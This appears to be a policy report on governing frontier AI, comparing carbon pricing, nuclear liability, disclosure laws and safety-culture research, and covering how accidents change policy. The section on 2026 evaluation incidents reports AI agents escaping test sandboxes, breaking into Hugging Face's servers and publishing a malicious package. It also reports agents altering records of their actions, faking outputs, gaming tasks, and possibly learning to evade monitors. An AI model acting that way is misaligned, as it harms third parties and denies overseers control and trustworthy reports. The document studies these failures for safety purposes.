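The external auditor is an improvement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire one by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. But the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an auditor that suits it.

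An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much that choice can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the truth was well above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to a random half of the factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The signatories could copy the central fund and the random assignment without waiting for a law. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, since two competent auditors can disagree about whether a model is safe.

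### When a price beats a cap

Governments that want more than promises can charge for a harmful activity or limit its total amount. If officials knew exactly what it cost companies to cut pollution, a tax and a limit could achieve the same result, because officials could work out which tax would produce the cut they wanted. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked which is better when officials don't know these costs.

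Suppose officials believe the 50th tonne of pollution costs $50 to cut and does $50 of damage, and each tonne costs $1 more to cut than the one before. They could set a cap that requires companies to cut 50 tonnes, or a tax of $50 a tonne, and expect the same result. Suppose every tonne really costs $20 more or $20 less to cut than they thought, with equal probability. Companies still cut 50 tonnes under the cap, but under the tax they cut 30 if cutting costs more than expected and 70 if it costs less.

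The table shows how much each policy loses on average compared with what officials would have chosen if they had known the cost.

| Damage avoided by cutting one more tonne | Loss with a cap | Loss with a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Always $50 | $200 | $0 |
| $50 for the 50th tonne, falling by $4 for each further tonne | $40 | $640 |

If every tonne does the same damage, it makes sense to cut more when cutting is cheap and less when it is expensive, and the tax makes companies do that. If damage rises steeply as pollution increases, the amount of pollution matters more than the cost, and the cap keeps the amount where it should be. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a cap is

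σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how steeply the cost of cutting rises, b is how steeply the benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the surprise about costs. In the example, σ² is 400 and c is 1, so the formula gives $200 when b is 0 and −$600 when b is 4. These are the differences between the columns. A price works better than a cap when c is larger than b, and worse when b is larger. The extreme case of a large b is a threshold beyond which damage suddenly jumps.

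Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that one year's emissions add little to the total, so each tonne emitted that year does nearly the same damage. Many economists have therefore preferred carbon taxes, though the European Union chose a cap with tradable permits. Both policies can reduce emissions. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes and found that at least 17 had done so, mostly by between 5 and 21 per cent. This evidence is stronger than any for pledges, but the reductions are far smaller than those needed to limit climate change.

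### Nothing in AI works like a tonne of carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally no matter who emits it or where. Officials can calculate emissions from the fuel burned, and emissions measure the cause of the harm directly. An AI regulator could try to price or cap computing power, capability or incidents, but none of these has all three properties.

Of the inputs to AI, computing power is the easiest to measure. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that it can be traced through chips and data centres and comes in countable units. They also discuss a physical cap that would limit how chips connect to each other, so that nobody could join enough of them for a very large training run.

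They also admit that better algorithms and small specialised models can defeat such limits. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, so a cap that initially blocked the model would no longer do so. A cap also treats harmless and dangerous systems alike, since a weather forecaster and a system that breaks into banks can take the same computing power to train. The "token tax" that Resources discusses has the same weakness as a safety measure, because it would fall equally on harmless and dangerous uses.

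Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but nobody has a unit of it that officials could tax. A government could forbid the release of any model that helps amateurs make a pathogen. That would ban one ability rather than cap a total, and it would rely on tests that a model may recognise as tests.

Incidents come closest to measuring harm itself, but only after it has happened, when a price can no longer prevent the catastrophe that matters most. Charging a company for every incident it reports would also give it a reason to report fewer. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by waiving penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes.

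If a government did decide to price or cap computing power, Weitzman's rule could favour a price, even though many people fear a threshold beyond which AI escapes control. A known threshold would favour a cap, but nobody knows where this one is, and as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, that uncertainty spreads the expected damage over a range. If a disaster costing $1 trillion were equally likely to begin at any size of training run from 50 to 150 units, each extra unit in that range would add the same $10 billion of expected damage, and the rule favours a price when the damage per unit is constant.

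But the rule assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to the amount of damage. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that caps do better if the two rise together. They probably do in AI, because a discovery that makes models more capable makes it costlier to hold them back and more dangerous not to. Companies would then be most willing to pay a fixed tax when the danger was greatest. This seems a good reason to prefer a cap, provided officials lower it as algorithms improve.

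### Liability for harms too large to pay for

Liability works like a price that a court sets after harm occurs. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and lawmakers don't have to know which precautions are best. Negligence law already covers some AI harms, but the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when experts disagree about what counts as reasonable.

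The law firm Arnold & Porter advises in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments like the White House accord can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Such commitments can also protect a careless company. King and Lenox noted that a chemical company could cite its membership of Responsible Care after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

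The harder problem is that bankruptcy limits a company's loss to what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, though the precaution would prevent $10 billion of expected damage. If the disaster would also destroy the courts, the company would expect to pay nothing and would ignore the risk.

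The United States met this problem with nuclear power. In 1957 insurers would cover at most $60 million in damages per reactor, and companies wouldn't build reactors without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act had the government cover another $500 million and limited liability to the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor operators. Each operator now buys $500 million of insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together, the insurance and the pool provide roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised only to consider what to do if damages exceed that amount.

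Because of the pool, victims of a serious accident can be confident of receiving some compensation, and each operator has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The pool's main disadvantage is that operators don't bear the cost of the worst accidents. Economists have struggled to estimate this hidden subsidy because it depends on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at more than $20 million per reactor a year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

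Removing the limit on liability would not ensure that a company could pay for the damage it caused. Japanese law set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but required insurance of only ¥120 billion for a site like Fukushima. The 2011 accident there has cost more than ¥20 trillion by official estimates, and the government had to rescue the operator so that it could keep paying.

Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should have a similar regime, with strict but limited liability for catastrophic accidents and compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, developers would pay even if they had been careful. Several conditions that helped the nuclear pool are weaker in AI. About 90 American reactors can share the cost of an accident, but there are only a few frontier developers. Radiation can be traced to a plant, but harm from AI can be harder to trace because a criminal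 may combine several companies' models or use one whose weights anyone can download. Insurers also dislike the risk that thousands of customers using the same model could suffer losses at once. In late 2025, several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for the worst risks in advance. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a risk of catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose it also had a one-in-100 chance of causing a related accident that did $50 million of damage. If the court would award punitive damages of $1 billion after the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment for the catastrophic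 risk would be $10 million, equal to the expected loss.

The arithmetic is sound, but the proposal requires a jury to accept the one-in-a-million figure, and estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are mostly guesses. The award in this example would also be 20 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Legislators could change the law of damages only within that limit. The proposal also does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

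### What reporting did and didn't change

Disclosure laws make companies publish facts about themselves and leave investors, customers and neighbours to react. Britain required companies listed on its main stock market to report their greenhouse gas emissions from 2013. Benedikt Downar and colleagues found that these companies' emissions then fell by about 8 per cent more than those of similar European companies, with no clear loss of profit. Sorabh Tomar found a similar fall among American facilities after a federal reporting rule took effect in 2010. This seems to be partly because managers could see how they compared with their rivals.

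Companies also found ways round the American rule, which exempted small emitters. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang found that owners of several power plants shifted some emissions to plants that didn't have to report. Voluntary reporting seems to achieve less. Julia Bingler and colleagues analysed the annual reports of companies that had endorsed a set of climate disclosure guidelines. They concluded that the companies' support was mostly "cheap talk", and that the companies chose which details to report so as to avoid the most important risks.

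An 8 per cent cut is worthwhile for such a cheap measure, but it is far below the 45 per cent that UNEP's path requires. Whether disclosure would work even this well for AI depends on what companies have to disclose. Emissions reports contain one number that anyone can compare across companies and years. A safety framework is a long document in the company's own terms, so managers can't use it to tell that they are 20 per cent worse than a rival. Standard counts, such as serious incidents per thousand hours of agents' work, would come closer to the comparable number that made climate reporting effective.

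Mandatory reporting also lets people check whether voluntary pledges work, even if it doesn't shame companies into improving. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the programme. Without a similar duty on all AI developers, nobody will be able to tell whether the accord's signatories become safer than other developers.

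### Which instruments the law has adopted

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure rules for frontier AI. The main laws in the European Union, California and New York all predate the incidents of 2026, and computing power determines which models they cover.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties start** | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
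| **Computing power that brings a model under the strictest rules** | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California |
| **Main duties** | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| **Time to report an incident** | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
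| **Largest fine** | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws sets a price or a cap. A developer above the threshold can train as large a model as it likes, as long as it meets the duties. The closest thing to a cap is the European Commission's power to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The fines also differ greatly in size. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion in Europe, whereas a $1 million fine in California would equal about ten minutes of its revenue.

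Liability has advanced less. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for victims to sue over AI, then withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a faulty AI system won't have to prove negligence. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or require developers to insure against a catastrophe. The European Union, California and New York have no AI counterpart to the Price-Anderson Act.

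The American state laws may not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July 2026. According to the accord, its steps might later become law. If Congress overrode the state laws before writing those steps into federal law, the United States would rely on promises alone, and developers would no longer have to file the incident reports that could show whether they were keeping those promises.

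## How organisations that run hazardous technology keep it safe or fail

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to describe how they manage risks and to report what goes wrong. These duties do little good unless people inside the company notice problems early and have the power to act on them. Sociologists have argued about what makes that possible since March 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partially melted down.

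### Perrow's normal accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island began when a pump stopped. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Backup pumps delivered no water at first, because workers had left other valves shut after maintenance. One instrument suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply when the reactor needed it.

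None of these faults alone would have melted a reactor. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such combinations are unavoidable in systems with two features. The first is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. The second is tight coupling, where events follow each other quickly and with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone has worked out what it is. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to recover from mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can see what is going wrong. A nuclear plant has both features. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they rarely happen.

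He also thought that no organisation could manage both complexity and tight coupling well, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise and tight coupling requires strict central control. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He advised giving up nuclear power.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead why some organisations that might be expected to have disasters have so few. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and aircraft carriers, on which very young crews launch and land jets within a minute of each other.

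These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma by switching between two ways of working. Carrier crews followed rank in routine work, but when flying became intense, whoever knew most about the problem took charge, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. Crews also took small errors seriously. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed the theory further, describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day its officers commended the sailor at a formal ceremony.

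### How NASA came to accept a warning sign

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, because hot gas burned through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but they accepted it after calculating that the seal could survive more than they had seen. Later damage then looked normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, which were incomplete, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

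After years of studying records and interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. She had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them. NASA had lowered its standard a little at a time, through proper procedures, and each safe flight seemed to confirm that the last decision was right. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* to a foam strike, another kind of damage that it had come to regard as routine.

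The three accounts disagree most clearly about experience and backups:

| | Perrow | High-reliability research | Vaughan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A long record without disaster** | Shows little, because the fatal combination may not have come up yet | Shows that good practice works, as long as people keep worrying | May make people accept more danger |
| **Backups** | Add interactions that nobody foresees | Catch errors | Can become a reason to tolerate damage |
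| **Best remedy** | Simpler and slower systems, or none | Training, attention and authority to stop work | People from outside who reopen settled decisions |

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the first two against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to support the optimists, but Sagan found a series of near misses, some of which backups had made worse. For example, the Air Force kept an armed bomber circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could check whether it had been destroyed. In 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station. If it had hit the station, the silence might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

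Perrow expected more accidents like Three Mile Island soon. Chernobyl and Fukushima happened elsewhere, but the United States has had no accident as bad in over forty years. His theory is consistent with almost any accident record, because it gives no timescale and there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records but didn't check whether organisations with bad records had the same habits.

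### Safety culture and how regulators measure it

After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, which happened during a safety test, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency began to write about "safety culture". In 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety issues an overriding priority and give them "the attention warranted by their significance". Few people would disagree with this definition, but it is hard to check whether an organisation meets it.

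The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a list of nine traits of a good safety culture in 2011, such as a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns. The list is a statement of policy, so the commission can't fine a plant for lacking a trait. Inspectors who work full time at each plant look for patterns in what they find, such as repeated failures to fix known faults. The industry also surveys its staff. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues compared survey results from almost every American nuclear site with the sites' performance. Better scores went with better performance at the time, but the evidence that they predicted later performance was less clear. It is therefore uncertain whether a good culture makes a plant run well or staff answer more positively when their plant is running well.

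Indicators can also miss serious damage. The regulator's performance indicators had given no warning when, in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining.

Aviation regulators concentrate more on what people do. They require airlines to run a safety management system, under which they must look for hazards and check whether their remedies work. Many airlines analyse data from ordinary flights, and some put observers in the cockpit to count errors that crews catch before they have consequences. For AI, counts like these are probably a better model than attitude surveys, because an employee may sincerely believe that safety comes first and still never read the test logs.

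### Six unlearned lessons

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) applies this research to AI. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Its main claim is that making a model safe doesn't make the whole system safe, because harm comes from how software, staff, incentives and users interact. The paper identifies six organisational causes of past disasters and matches each to a habit in AI development.

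| Cause | Disasters | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor perception of risk** | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| **Incentives** | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who can't block a release |
| **Permanent rush** | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Talk of an "AI race" and rapid releases |
| **No bad news** | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Sending awkward findings through lawyers and publicists |
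| **Safe parts, unsafe system** | Chernobyl, many cybersecurity failures | Relying on filters around a model |
| **Passing the blame down** | Uber's self-driving car, Air France 447, Chernobyl | Making a human "in the loop" answer for the machine's errors |

Risk staff at one bank ran a test that showed rising interest rates could ruin it. The bank responded by changing the test's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

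Kroll and colleagues built the list by reading existing studies of well-known disasters, and they say it isn't exhaustive. The method can show that these causes occur, but not how much each one matters. They don't look at organisations that rushed without having a disaster, which may be most of those that rushed. Chernobyl appears in three of the six rows, so the list doesn't show which cause was decisive there. The Navy never established why the *Scorpion* sank, so its loss is weak evidence about the effects of shortening an overhaul.

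They warn that managers can't simply impose a culture, and cite experiments in which assigning a colleague to play devil's advocate had little effect on a group because everyone knew the dissent was an act. The important thing is whether the organisation has agreed in advance that a certain warning will stop the work. They found a working example in the technology industry, where engineers who keep large websites running often have an "error budget", a fixed amount of failure after which new features have to wait. Executives can override it, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

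The paper also rejects questions about risk "from AI" itself, arguing that they distract from organisations. In the month the paper came out, AI agents attacked a company unrelated to their tests.

### When AI agents under test reached real systems

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in environments it had tried to seal off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

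OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. On the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, the agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board. They attacked Hugging Face a few days later. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, a detail Willison (2026) picks out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

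OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several organisational causes. The company hadn't applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests, and it wasn't running the monitors it had for reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but that comparison is a little generous because it had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The test was also badly suited to agents that don't give up. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded models for similar cheating during training.

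The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of advance commitment.

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic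 managed to contact had noticed anything.

Here the agents didn't have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had left them with internet access. Anthropic had told them they had none, and nobody had checked the connection. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and that its security work that spring had overlooked third-party tests. It also said that by spring it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

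Careful configuration would not have prevented everything. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that one of the same models had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where it was meant to have internet access.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It happened in January and took Anthropic about seven months to find. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The company also withdrew its first explanation, that these were mostly operational failures by models that thought they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed the package incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

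Neither company blames pressure to release a model in its account. Anthropic comes closest, with its admission about the pace of training. OpenAI never planned to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a launch date may not have mattered much. But a company that investigates itself also has little reason to name commercial pressure. The independent board that examined the loss of *Columbia* did find that a deadline had influenced NASA's managers.

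### What outsiders could check

No independent body has examined the AI incidents with that freedom. OpenAI let in three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on the company's premises. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), which left out the missed warnings of May and June. Greenblatt's summary of the work (2026) adds that the agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies. The review is good evidence about what the agents did, but almost everything known about why the organisation failed comes from OpenAI.

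Congressman Greg Casar (2026) raised similar questions about Anthropic's detection record in a September letter to the company. He complained that there was no indication its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He again asked who was responsible for checking the logs, when staff had to tell their leaders about an incident, and whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before Anthropic began its review on 23 July.

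Access has improved since then. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Nuclear inspectors also work inside each plant, but they have a legal right to be there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take many of the reasons on trust. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

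### Explanation or new labels?

Perrow's theory fits part of the OpenAI case. A shared software service, a set of unsolvable tasks and training that had rewarded cheating combined in a way nobody foresaw, and staff repaired the service without understanding what had broken it. Like Chernobyl, the accident happened during a test meant to improve safety. But more than six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack. People had time to react, so the system wasn't tightly coupled, and by Perrow's definition this was mostly an avoidable accident. Anthropic's incidents were simpler still, because checking the connection would have prevented them.

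Vaughan's account seems to fit the decision of 27 June and the reviewers who dismissed correct warnings. It requires people to examine a sign of danger, accept it, and then judge later signs by the lower standard. The sighting in May never reached the people who made the later decisions, so it is closer to structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's ideas, in which the division of work keeps knowledge from those who need it. She could tell the two apart at NASA because she had the memos, but neither AI company has published records that show what its staff were thinking.

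High-reliability research mostly describes these cases in different words. After any accident, someone can say that the organisation paid too little attention to small failures. The six causes that Kroll and colleagues list have the same weakness, because a reader could fit the incidents under most of them and would learn little from doing so.

The theories make different predictions about the new safeguards, so future incidents could help test them. Perrow's theory implies that some accident will start in the added layers of monitoring. If Vaughan is right, a quiet year will lead staff to dismiss more alerts as false, including some real ones. The Berkeley researchers would expect a company whose junior staff actually stop tests to find its incidents sooner than its rivals find theirs. Checking these predictions requires little more than records of when each incident began, who noticed it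 first, and what they did next. Companies could publish these records without revealing how they train their models.

### Where the lessons stop

The older industries had far more experience to learn from. Commercial reactors have run for a total of more than 20,000 reactor-years, while Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills only in February 2025. Experience of AI also goes out of date quickly. METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. AI developers change their models every few months, so they have less chance to improve as an aircraft carrier's crew does, by doing nearly the same thing thousands of times.

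Failure rates for AI models are unsettled because they depend so heavily on the situation. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. When it built a similar test that had no permitted solution, the worst of its models took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer ones about 30 per cent. Neither figure is a general failure rate, because nobody knows how often real use will resemble the second test. Even in simpler areas, researchers often leave out the uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that studies of bias in hiring tools gave no estimate of variability for 75 per cent of their results.

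The most serious limit of the comparison is that, unlike a reactor, an AI agent tries to achieve something. An agent that pursues an assigned task stubbornly enough can work against the people supervising it, even if it has no other goals. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task they were given, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack. But Greenblatt reports that agents tried to alter the records of what they had done, and that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained output they had faked on purpose, though the fakes were easy to spot. Accident investigators can rely on flight recorders partly because aircraft don't try to alter them. Backup safeguards also lose some of their value. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the package incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

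All the safest industries learn from near misses, but in AI this can backfire. Correcting a confusing airline chart does not change the terrain, but penalising a model for behaviour that a monitor caught does change the model, which may learn either to stop the behaviour or to evade the monitor. Anthropic says it adjusted the monitor in its training environments to reduce this danger. Developers could also keep some monitors out of training entirely, so that they still have a check that no model has been trained against.

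## When an accident changes policy

OpenAI and Anthropic promised changes to their own procedures soon after discovering what their agents had done. Governments move more slowly because, after an accident, they still need a proposed law and the votes to pass it. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams of activity that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should address. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that an issue reaches the government's agenda when the three streams meet in a brief "policy window". People who favour a particular solution try to have it ready by then.

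Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland defined the idea precisely enough to study it. His definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes, requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare. It must also harm a particular place or group, or show that it could be harmed, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter.

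Events of this kind favour people who want change. In a summary of Birkland's work, Mowl gives three reasons: attention makes people judge current policy more harshly, those in power have less time to present their own version of the event, and campaigners find it easier to mobilise. But attention is only the first stage. Later researchers distinguished an agenda window, in which a proposal is linked to a problem, from a decision window, in which someone has to assemble a majority. American school shootings regularly open the agenda window but seldom the decision window, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

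### Bhopal, Jupiter and the weather

The gas leak at Bhopal, India, in December 1984 led to a law in the United States. The following August, gas escaped from another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, and more than 150 people needed medical attention (Wolf, 1996, *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*). In 1986 Congress passed the law, which requires the toxic-release reports that King and Lenox used.

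EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory Program?* describes how the two accidents strengthened demands that workers and communities in several states were already making. Some states had passed right-to-know laws of their own, so Congress had models to copy. Congress was also renewing the programme that cleans up toxic waste sites, which gave it a convenient bill for the new rules.

The ready-made proposal didn't quite fit the accident, because Bhopal was a sudden release and most of what factories had to report was routine pollution. Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, pointed out that protecting people near chemical plants requires accident prevention as well as emergency planning. In 1990, Congress added federal duties to prevent such accidents.

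Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, television viewers could see the damage, and public anger ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The effects of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island were intangible, and politicians were already divided over nuclear power. Birkland concluded that this accident had less concrete results.

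The asteroid programme shows that an event can help change policy without hurting anyone. In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left huge dark scars in its atmosphere, according to NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* (2019). A proposal was already available in the Spaceguard Report, which came out in 1992. Congress had asked NASA for the study in 1991, under the leadership of Congressman George Brown, according to a NASA obituary of him.

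The comet helped the astronomers' case, but it took them decades to get most of the money. A year after the impact, the astronomer David Morrison told the Los Angeles Times, "We haven't exploited it very well" (*Impact on Jupiter Has Few Reverberations*). Some search programmes had lost their funding. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre within ten years. *Shoemaker-Levy 9* gives some of the credit for this to two Hollywood films about impacts released that year. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for it. NASA's planetary defence budget later grew more than fortyfold in a decade, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), but by January 2019 NASA had found only 40 per cent of the objects Congress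 had specified.

Extreme weather has had much less effect than its death toll might suggest. In 2019 Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on whether experiencing weather changes people's opinions about the climate. They found mixed evidence and at most a weak effect. The studies were hard to compare because they measured such different things. David Konisky and colleagues found that Americans who had recently experienced extreme weather were slightly more concerned about climate change, but that less recent events made no difference.

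Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger studied Californian ballot measures on climate policy and found that support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within five kilometres of a recent wildfire. The effect nearly disappeared at fifteen kilometres and was close to zero in Republican areas.

The four cases in the table suggest what an accident needs if it is to change policy.

| | Clear cause | Responsible party | Proposal ready | Organised supporters | Result |
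|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bhopal and Institute** | Yes | Union Carbide | State right-to-know laws | Workers, neighbours, environmental groups | Disclosure law in 1986 |
| ***Exxon Valdez*** | Yes | Exxon | Years of stalled bills | Environmental groups | Oil spill law in 1990 |
| **Comet on Jupiter** | Yes | Nobody | Spaceguard Report | A few astronomers and a congressman | A search goal in 1998, large budgets much later |
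| **Extreme weather** | Partly, since storms happened before warming | Billions of emitters | Many | Yes, against strong opposition | Small, short-lived changes in opinion |

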